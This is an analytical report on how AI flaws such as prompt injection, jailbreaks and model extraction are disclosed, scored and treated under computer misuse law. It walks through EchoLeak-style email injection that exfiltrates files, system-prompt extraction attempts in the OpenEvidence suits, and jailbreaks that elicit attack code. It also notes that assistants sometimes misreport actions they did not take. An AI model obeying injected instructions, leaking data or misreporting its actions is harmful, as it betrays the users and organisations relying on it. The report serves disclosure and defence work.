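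The second question is a good one, because thousands of records each stating that some model can be copied would help nobody. But NVIDIA, which publishes models itself, leaves most of the work of preventing these attacks to application developers, who often cannot do it. It attributes extraction to weak "access control and output handling", yet access control does not stop a paying customer from copying a model. A bank that builds on another company's model cannot retrain it to resist altered inputs. Some models are also much easier to attack than others, and buyers would benefit from knowing which. They would learn more from published test results than from a CVE number.

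### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

The security researcher Joseph Thacker argues that prompt injection is usually a way of delivering an attack, not a vulnerability. Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, disagrees, but illustrates Thacker's view with a hose that carries poisoned water into a garden. The hose is the means of delivery, the poison is the attack, and the plants' susceptibility to poison is the vulnerability. Applied to EchoLeak, Thacker's view would focus attention on Copilot's ability to send data out through an image address rather than on the stranger's email.

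Miessler replies that a weakness is still a vulnerability when nobody can patch it. The Pope's role requires him to walk among crowds, for example, but doing so still exposes him to attackers. Calling the exposure a vulnerability also keeps people looking for alternatives, such as a body double. For language models, the alternative might be a new design that separates instructions from data. Miessler adds that SQL injection involves the same confusion of commands with data, and that everybody calls it a vulnerability.

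NVIDIA uses SQL injection to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The database runs the query as designed, so the flaw is in the application that passed it an unsafe query. Much of this conflict disappears if we distinguish a type of mistake from an individual flaw. Prompt injection is a recognised type with its own CWE entry, but a CVE number requires a particular product in which somebody can change something. EchoLeak qualified because Microsoft could close the route that the data took. A report does not qualify if it shows only that a model sometimes follows instructions in a web page, without identifying a product or consequence.

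Miessler accepts much the same rule for bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Companies receive many reports that demonstrate only an injection, and he thinks reporters should have to show a specific attack and its impact.

The disagreement matters more after a fix, because a team that sees injection as only a way to deliver an attack may close the case once it has blocked the reported route, while Miessler would keep the underlying weakness on the list of open risks. Researchers found EchoLeak in Copilot only six months after Microsoft had fixed a similar leak, which supports his view.

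### What AI vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists, then searched bounty platforms, company websites and the web for each company's disclosure policy (its rules for reporting flaws). They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), not even a security email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

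The researchers then counted how often those policies declared each kind of flaw in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Broken authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
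| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages come from very few policies. If one more company had excluded adversarial examples instead of including them, the share would have fallen from 80% to 60%. A company may also treat AI flaws as vulnerabilities in practice even if its policy omits them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched one that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code.

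Vendors accept reports of access violations most readily, but whether access was permitted does not explain their other decisions in the table. They mostly accept reports of model extraction and mostly reject reports of jailbreaks, although both attacks can consist entirely of permitted queries. Self-interest explains more, since a vendor loses intellectual property when its model is copied.

Google gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the "user's own session", and preventing all of them may be infeasible. The second reason applies equally to extraction, yet Google accepts reports of extraction. The first reason is convincing when a jailbreak produces a rude poem, but much weaker when it produces working attack code, because the people harmed may never have used the service.

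Other companies gave reasons that apply to more than jailbreaks. Eight excluded AI flaws with no demonstrable impact, seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model, and five excluded results that nobody could reproduce reliably.

Few AI flaws reach the CVE list. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, and labelled 1.57% of them, about 2,000, as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on. Only about 670 involved attacks on AI itself, such as evasion or prompt injection.

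These figures do not show how common such attacks are, since many vendors never assign numbers to them. The smallest category is also sensitive to classification errors. If the agents wrongly put one in 200 ordinary records into it, those errors would account for about 640 of its 670 records.

### Rules at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's November 2025 policy generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software the company distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers, and it excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft does assign CVE numbers to some flaws on its servers, including EchoLeak, so a similar flaw might appear on the CVE list if it were in Copilot but not in ChatGPT.

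OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks through a separate programme. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept being graded on criteria they cannot see. Anthropic also has an open channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. This channel pays nothing, but anyone may submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies.

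Google DeepMind excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, and Google relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they let users complain about a particular answer but not describe a jailbreak method. Google and Microsoft have both accepted reports of model extraction since 2023.

Microsoft also publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. According to Piao and colleagues, it describes adversarial inputs as producing "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Read strictly, this description would exclude an input that fools the model only some of the time.

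Secrecy serves a purpose because criminals can use a published jailbreak immediately, until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center.

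Without such a body, a report can go without a human response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

### Severity scores for jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 because of one jailbreak, and Anthropic shut off public access to the model. Researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently used the jailbreak to extract information useful for cyberattacks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that several weaker models could do the same things in Anthropic's tests. The government and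 Anthropic had no common scale for comparing their views.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | The score is high when |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model's output takes attackers, including experts, well beyond the tools they already have |
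| Breadth | The same technique works for many tasks or targets |
| Ease of weaponisation | Somebody who knows the technique needs little skill or effort to mount an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others.

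Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given attackers something no other tool could. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same output would score CJS-0 today, which is why a CJS level needs to be reported with a date.

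Unlike CVSS, the scale does not measure the privileges an attacker needs. That suits jailbreaks, since any customer can attempt one. Resilient Cyber objects that the scale also leaves out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same technique is much more serious against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. The CVSS base score also leaves out context, namely whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and how exposed the affected system is. For such reasons, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS.

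The discoverability axis could also discourage responsible reporting. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero on it, while a published one gets the maximum score. If a company based rewards on the total score, a researcher who reported a jailbreak privately could earn less than one who posted it online. The company could avoid this by leaving discoverability out when it sets the reward.

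There are several competing scales. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* measures breadth by the number of models and vendors a technique affects, whereas CJS uses the number of tasks. OWASP is developing a score for AI flaws in general, starting with agents. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed another system, modelled on CVSS, to grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Resilient Cyber would prefer a single scale maintained by an independent organisation, because AI developers that run their own scales would be grading their own products.

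### Triage of four reports

| Report | Who should fix it | Identifier | Basis for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaked API key | The account holder | None, unless a vendor built the key into a product | What the key can reach and spend |
| A jailbreak | The model's developer | Usually none | CJS for cyberattacks, otherwise the developer's own scale |
| An injected email that sends out files | The assistant's developer | CWE-1427, and a CVE number if the vendor's policy allows | CVSS |
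| A copied model | The company that runs the query service | Usually none | Cost of copying and harm the copy can do |

#### The leaked key

Suppose a researcher finds a company's API key in a public code repository. The company should revoke it immediately, and the model provider can suspend it if the company does not respond. There is no product to update, so a CVE number would serve no purpose. But if a software maker put the same key in every copy of its app, customers would need a new version, so the flaw could get a CVE number. It would come under CWE-798, the use of hard-coded credentials.

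A leaked key does little harm if it has a monthly limit of $50. Without a limit, an attacker could use it to make hundreds of thousands of paid calls overnight, and if the key also opens stored files, the attacker could expose customers' data.

The reporter should send the location, the date and the last few characters of the key, and does not need to use the key. The company can match those characters to its own records and test the key itself. One attempt is enough, since a key either works or does not. After revoking the key, the company should confirm that the service rejects it and search its logs for earlier use by strangers.

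#### The jailbreak

If a customer reports a way of wording requests that gets a hosted model to write attack code, the model's developer can retrain the model or adjust the filters around it. Developers can often fix a particular jailbreak, even though they cannot prevent all of them. After the Amazon report, for example, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If the customer found the jailbreak in another company's app, that company may be unable to fix it and should forward the report to the model's developer.

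The report should include the exact prompts, the model version, the settings, the date, and the number of successes and attempts in fresh conversations. A claim that the prompts "usually work" is not enough. If they worked in 12 of 20 attempts, the true success rate is probably between about 39% and 78%. To assess capability gain, the developer also needs an expert to check that the attack code works, and needs to compare the code with what freely available tools produce.

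A triage team can easily dismiss a real jailbreak by trying it too few times. If a jailbreak works on 20% of attempts, a team that tries it three times has about a 50% chance of never seeing it work. The team would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A rule that counts only jailbreaks that work every time would exclude some that a persistent criminal could use.

#### The injected email

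If an outsider's email gets a company's assistant to send the outsider internal files, the assistant's developer is responsible for fixing this, because the developer decides which tools the assistant has and when it needs approval. Until the fix is ready, customers can withdraw the assistant's permission to send files. Better training of the underlying model would help, but the developer should not wait for it.

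CVSS works fairly well here because the outsider ends up with files that the access policy denies them. The attack is remote and simple, and needs no account and no action from the victim. It causes a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity. Because the harm extends beyond the flawed component, version 3.1 uses a slightly different formula, which gives 9.3, the score Microsoft gave EchoLeak. If the scorer counts the employee's question to the assistant as an action by the victim, the score falls to 8.2.

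CVSS has no direct measure of how often an attack works. This attack succeeds only once in 50 tries, but it would be a mistake to rate it as complex for that reason, because the outsider can send more emails. Rating it as complex would reduce the score from 9.3 to 7.5.

The reporter should use test accounts and a harmless file that contains a unique phrase. The evidence should include the email, the assistant's permissions, a log of its tool calls, and a record from the receiving server showing that the phrase arrived. A message from the assistant saying it sent the file is weak evidence, because models sometimes report actions they did not take. The reporter should also repeat the test with an ordinary email in place of the malicious one, because if the assistant still sends the file, the malicious email is not the cause.

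#### The copied model

A customer might show a lender that they have rebuilt its credit model using its answers to their queries. The lender, or whoever runs the service for it, can respond by limiting queries and returning less detail. This report would fail NVIDIA's second question because the same technique works on similar models everywhere, but it may still qualify for a bounty. If the service had also returned exact probabilities that the lender meant to withhold, that would be an ordinary software bug, and a CVE number would make sense if other lenders used the same software.

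The severity of a report about a copied model depends on how much the copy cost to make and what someone could do with it. If ten cents' worth of queries produces a copy that lets applicants work out how to get a bad loan approved, the problem is serious even if the lender never planned to sell the model.

A high rate of agreement between the copy and the original can be misleading. If the lender's model approves 90% of applicants, a program that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time. The lender should ask for the copy's results on new applications, with approvals and refusals counted separately, and compare them with the results of a model trained without the original's answers. The lender also needs to know how many queries and accounts were used to make the copy.

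After changing the service, the lender should have someone repeat the attack and measure how much the cost has risen.

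## Working out whether an attack is unlawful access

A company that receives a report of an attack may want to know whether it can sue the attacker or call the police, and a researcher who sends such a report may worry about the same thing. The three-question test does not settle this, because it is based on the owner's access policy, while a court applies a statute. A stolen key is an easy case under both, but jailbreaks and confused deputies are much harder for the courts.

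### Two clauses of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, identify two of the CFAA's clauses as the most relevant to attacks on machine learning.

The access clause applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information from a protected computer. Courts read "protected computer" to include anything connected to the internet. Roughly, a stranger who breaks in acts without authorisation, while an account holder who reaches information the account does not cover exceeds authorised access. The Act defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information "in the computer" that the person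 is not entitled to obtain or alter.

The damage clause applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage here means making data, software or a computer system less intact or less available. The clause does not require access, so it can cover someone who never enters the victim's system; courts have applied it to floods of email, for example.

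Breaking either clause is a crime, and victims can also sue. A company that sues usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Loss mainly means what the company spends on investigation and repairs, and what it loses when service is interrupted. If a customer copies a lender's credit model for ten cents, the lender might not reach the threshold, even if the model is worth millions.

### Eight attacks under the two clauses

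Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues imagined a paying customer of an image recognition service who cannot see the model or its training data. The customer has accepted terms, based on Google's, that forbid reverse engineering the service, disrupting it or building databases from its outputs.

When the paper was written, US appeals courts disagreed about the access clause. Under the broad reading, a person exceeded authorised access by using it for an improper purpose, which could include breaking terms of service. Under the narrow reading, a person exceeded authorised access only by getting past a technical barrier to reach information that was off limits for any purpose.

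| Attack | Access clause, narrow reading | Access clause, broad reading | Damage clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing (extraction) | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

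On the narrow reading, only software exploits and supply-chain attacks that involve a break-in violate the access clause, because only they get past a technical barrier. Somebody who uploads a malicious model from their own account has not passed a barrier, so the narrow reading would probably not cover them.

The answers in the broad column depend on the contract. A court might treat copying a model as reverse engineering, or membership inference as a step towards building a database. Evasion gets a No because the sample terms don't forbid it, but another company's terms easily could.

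The damage column is less convincing. Poisoning changes the model, as it did with the chatbot Tay, so it is fairly natural to say that it impairs the system's integrity. But the table also counts reprogramming as damage and evasion as no damage, although both leave the model's weights unchanged and other customers still get their usual answers. It is hard to see why getting a classifier to count squares would impair its integrity if getting it to misread a stop sign does not.

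Even poisoning may be hard to prosecute when the attacker only publishes web pages. A prosecutor would have to show that publishing a page counts as transmitting it to a developer whose crawler later collects it, and that the publisher intended to damage that developer's model.

### Van Buren and the gates

The Supreme Court settled much of the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to obtain the information, even though he did so for an improper reason. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them.

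The Court described this as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. A person either can or cannot enter a system, and the same is true of each area within it. This is close to a lookup in the access matrix, where the user's motive is irrelevant.

The decision rules out most of the entries in the broad column. A customer who queries a credit model in order to copy it receives only answers that any customer may receive, and under the decision the purpose of copying doesn't make that access unlawful. The Court also said that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files, which is another reason to doubt the answer for reprogramming.

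The Court left open, in a footnote, whether only a technical barrier can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. Suppose a service's software lets customers open a folder of test results, but its contract forbids it. A court could decide that the contract closes the gate. A term that forbids customers from training a rival model on the service's answers is different, because it restricts what they do with information they may obtain. An owner who wants to rely on the access clause would be safer with a working permission check than with either term.

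### Whether a jailbreak passes a gate

*When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that a jailbreak can be access without authorisation. (Kilovaty calls the attack prompt injection, but the main examples are users who get a chatbot to produce forbidden content.) Kilovaty treats code that stops a person from doing something as a gate, including the code in an AI system that separates permitted content from forbidden content. On this view, a user who deliberately gets past that code has done much the same as a hacker who gets past a login page.

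Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, argues that text a model composes on request is "information" just as much as a stored record is, and that the wording of a prompt can prove intent. For example, a model refused to write a post encouraging drunk driving until researchers added a string of letters and symbols designed to defeat the refusal, which nobody would type by accident. Kilovaty describes the offence as exceeding authorised access and suggests ways to limit prosecution to harmful and dangerous cases.

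The argument relies on the restrictions being "hard-coded", which is mostly wrong because a model learns its refusals from examples. A separate filter is more like a gate, since ordinary software withholds the answer when the filter is triggered. But it checks the content of a message, not whether the sender is allowed into some part of the system.

Kilovaty acknowledges a related difficulty. The legal scholar Orin Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump" and argues that only getting past a real barrier should be a crime. A model's refusal looks like a speed bump if the user can get past it by adding "for a novel", and more like a real barrier if it withstands months of expert work. This distinction is an awkward basis for a criminal offence because the user may not know which kind of refusal it is before trying.

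A bigger problem is that the user does not seem to enter anywhere new, since they send text to the same model and receive text back both before and after the jailbreak. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues argue similarly that an evasion attack tricks the system into a wrong response without getting past a technological barrier. Their paper predates today's chatbots, but the same reasoning applies. The definition of exceeding authorised access also refers to information "in the computer", and instructions that a model generates on the spot were not stored there in any ordinary sense. The case for unlawful access would be stronger if a jailbreak got the model to reproduce a confidential record from its training data.

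The theory would also cover a lot of ordinary behaviour. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose, gets a refusal and rewords the question has deliberately got past a restriction. Kilovaty would leave such cases alone, but that depends on prosecutors holding back, and a company suing a competitor has no reason to do so.

#### The comparison with SQL injection

Kilovaty compares jailbreaks with SQL injection, which Kerr regards as unauthorised and illegal. Both attacks use text to make a system do something its developer tried to prevent, although only SQL injection has a reliable technical fix. For the access clause, what the attacker gets matters more.

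| Attack | What the attacker gets | Was it in an area closed to the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection on a shop's website | Other customers' orders | Yes |
| An employee tricks an agent into searching the personnel database | Colleagues' salaries | Yes |
| A customer tricks a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions | The instructions | Arguably, if the owner withheld them from customers |
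| A customer jailbreaks a chatbot | New text on a forbidden subject | Probably not |

The comparison works well for the employee and the agent because the records already existed, the employee had no right to them, and the agent did what a vulnerable website does in an SQL injection attack. It works badly for the jailbreak because, after *Van Buren*, a paying customer who only rewords prompts probably does not break the access clause, though a court could disagree. Doing the same with a stolen key, as Microsoft alleges the Storm-2139 defendants did, is an access problem regardless of what the prompts contain.

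### The OpenEvidence suits

OpenEvidence, whose AI system answers doctors' medical questions, sued three competitors in 2025, alleging that they had tried to extract its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The suits had separate dockets, though reports sometimes treat them as one case.

| Defendant | Court | Filed | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical and its co-founder Louis Mullie | Massachusetts federal court, 1:25-cv-10471 | February 2025 | Dropped in October 2025, with the right to refile |
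| Veracity Health | Federal court for northern California | June 2025 | Settlement reported to the court on 31 October 2025 |
| Doximity | Massachusetts federal court | June 2025 | Still contested in late November 2025 |

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed against Pathway, alleges dozens of attempts. In one, Mullie allegedly asked about a drug's side effects, told the system to ignore that question, and asked for its system prompt. OpenEvidence also cites the input "Haha pwned!!" as a sign that Mullie knew this was wrong. The complaint does not establish how much Pathway obtained.

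The complaint also alleges that Mullie registered by posing as a medical professional in Florida and using that person's identification number. OpenEvidence gives full access only to licensed medical professionals, so if the allegation is true, Mullie committed an access violation before typing any prompt. Getting the service to reveal instructions that Mullie could not read directly would be a separate step, in which the service acted as a confused deputy. A court could have ruled for OpenEvidence on the false identity alone, without deciding whether extracting a prompt is hacking. A case against a doctor who tried the same prompts from a genuine account would have been a better test of that question.

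OpenEvidence compared ordinary testing of a competitor's product to buying a bottle of soda and tasting it, and prompt extraction to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. The factory comparison fits the alleged impersonation, but sending the prompts is more like repeatedly asking the company's staff for the recipe until someone gives it away.

Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, Pathway argued that its app was older than OpenEvidence's product, and accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretences. Doximity then bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit and planned to press the allegations in another one.

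Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that in the second case, OpenEvidence accused Veracity of breaking its terms of service to get access and information. The settlement left only the Doximity suit. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) lists Doximity's September request to dismiss that suit and a November filing in which two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation". The Pathway and Veracity suits ended without resolving whether extracting a system prompt violates the CFAA.

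### Amazon v. Perplexity

A court has ruled on the different question of who accesses a website when an agent uses it. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant, which users can ask to shop on Amazon through their logged-in accounts. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise this, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

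Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026, a district judge agreed that Amazon was likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued.

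The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out how the court understood the Assistant:

1. The browser, on the user's own computer, fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant sends a picture of the page and the user's request to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

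Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court held that accessing a computer means entering it, and that the Act applies to people and companies rather than tools. It therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had sent messages on Facebook. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity. Courts are supposed to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, even in a civil case if the same words define a crime.

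In terms of the access matrix, the court looked only at the user's row. Security engineers often give an agent its own row, and Amazon likewise wanted separate rules for shoppers and their agents. Under the court's reading of the CFAA, Perplexity's Assistant cannot itself commit an access violation, though a person might commit one by using it.

#### What the court did not decide

The opinion assesses Amazon's chance of winning on the evidence so far, so it is not a final judgment. It covers one agent on one website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the result could differ for a more independent agent, or for a company whose servers contact the website directly. Many agents run on their developers' servers, and for those *Power Ventures* may still be the closer precedent.

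The court did not decide whether a user breaks the law by sending an agent where the site's owner has forbidden it. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote according to which Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. He asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against those users. The court also left open claims against Perplexity under other laws.

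Yona, a writer for the legal site FindLaw, reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the judges had ignored an earlier precedent and the district court's findings of fact. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the ruling in place.

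Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon proves that the servers did more than the judges believed, the question of access could come up again. The same week, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse with a notice that also cited Amazon's conditions of use.

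### Indirect injection and the absent attacker

In the EchoLeak attack, a stranger could send one email and receive a company's confidential files without logging in. The three-question test treats Copilot as a confused deputy. The CFAA has no such category, so a prosecutor would have to say who accessed the files without authorisation.

Under *Amazon*, Perplexity's Assistant is not the one responsible, and a court might well say the same of Copilot. The employee was entitled to the files and had no idea that an answer would leak them. That leaves the stranger, who would probably cite *Amazon* in defence. Perplexity sent instructions to software on somebody else's computer, and the court held that this alone was not access. A prosecutor could reply that Perplexity's instructions served the user's request, whereas the stranger's worked against the employee. This reply is strong because the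 court put a lot of weight on the user's direction, but the court did not address it in its opinion.

Federal criminal law offers another route because it punishes a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if that person did it directly. The stranger would have committed a crime by entering the company's files, so a prosecutor could argue that getting Copilot to do it is also a crime. California's law may fit even better because it covers a person who causes unauthorised access, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

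The damage clause is simpler to apply when the injected text destroys something. If an email tells an agent to delete a folder and the agent obeys, the sender has transmitted information and impaired the availability of data, and nobody has to prove access. The clause does not help much with theft, because copying files leaves them intact. The law may therefore be clearer about injections that delete data than about injections that steal it.

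### Computer misuse law in the UK and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The attacker does not have to enter the system that holds the data. An outsider whose email gets an assistant to send out files has caused a computer to perform a function to obtain data. The Act's wording therefore suits indirect injection better than the CFAA's access clause does.

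A separate UK offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), which concerned an earlier version of that offence, a former employee sent a company about five million emails. The High Court held that a company that accepts email consents to ordinary messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt its system. The same reasoning could apply to a customer who is allowed to query a model but floods it with inputs chosen to slow it down. It is less clear whether the reasoning could apply to a jailbreak, which usually leaves the service running normally.

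The EU's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalize intentional access "without right" that infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Using a stolen password clearly qualifies. Much as in the US, whether a jailbreak qualifies depends on whether a model's refusal is a security measure and whether the user gained access to anything by getting past it. The directive's preamble adds that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings over access. National laws can be stricter, so the answer may depend on the country.

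### Claims that do not need an access violation

#### Contract

An owner who cannot show unlawful access may still have a claim for breach of contract. If a provider's terms forbid customers from training a rival model on its answers, a customer who does so breaches the contract, even if the queries themselves were ordinary. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit found in 2022 that hiQ's collection of data from public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking. Later that year, a district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

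A contract binds only the people who accept it, so it is little use against a stranger who emails an instruction to a company's assistant. It is also little use against a distiller who signed up under a false name and lives abroad. Even against a known customer, the owner has to prove how much the breach cost.

#### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can apply to people who never signed an agreement, but in the US it treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret. A customer who works out a lender's credit model from its answers could claim to have reverse engineered it. The lender might cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor used a bot to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a website that gave them to anyone for free. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many quotes was not automatically proper just because each one was publicly available. Courts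 have rarely had to apply that idea to learned models, but it fits extraction well, since answers that are harmless individually become valuable when collected.

A secret also loses protection if others can readily ascertain it by proper means. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that the Pathway case raised this issue for system prompts but did not resolve it. If a chatbot reveals its system prompt to anyone who repeats the request, the owner will have trouble showing that the prompt was secret. Records of filters, refusals and blocked accounts would help the owner show that it tried to protect the prompt.

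#### Copyright and other rules

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes an early ruling that bot detection and CAPTCHAs can count as such measures, even if human visitors can see the same content. By contrast, Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) reports a ruling that ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone but does not block them, is not circumvention. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions would not easily fall under this law, because the refusal it bypasses does not protect a copyrighted work.

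Courts, schools and employers can also enforce their own rules on honest conduct. In 2026, a Brazilian court imposed a fine for hidden instructions meant for an AI system. An employer could reject an applicant for hiding instructions in a CV without showing that the applicant had gained access to anything.

Laws on fraud, extortion or sexual images may apply to what a person does with a model's output. If a customer jailbreaks a model to write malware and then uses the malware to break into a hospital's network, the break-in violates the CFAA whether or not the jailbreak was lawful.

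### Protection for good-faith researchers

Researchers test systems in the same ways that attackers do, so the narrow reading of the CFAA protects them too. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues argued before *Van Buren* that a narrow reading would improve security. A broad reading mostly deters the people who would report flaws, because researchers give up projects over terms of service that criminals ignore. A company that cannot rely on its terms also has more reason to build better defences.

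In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to improve security or safety. It does not protect somebody who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. It does not bind state prosecutors, other countries or companies that sue, and the department can change it. A researcher who studies biased or dangerous answers might have to argue that those are security flaws to be covered.

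Permission from the owner is better protection, because access within its limits is authorised. Many companies promise in their disclosure policies not to sue people who follow the rules. Few of those policies mention AI flaws and several exclude jailbreaks, so researchers should check the scope. A company can give permission only for what it controls. If a researcher tests an assistant by emailing a prompt injection to a real customer, the assistant's developer cannot consent on the customer's behalf.

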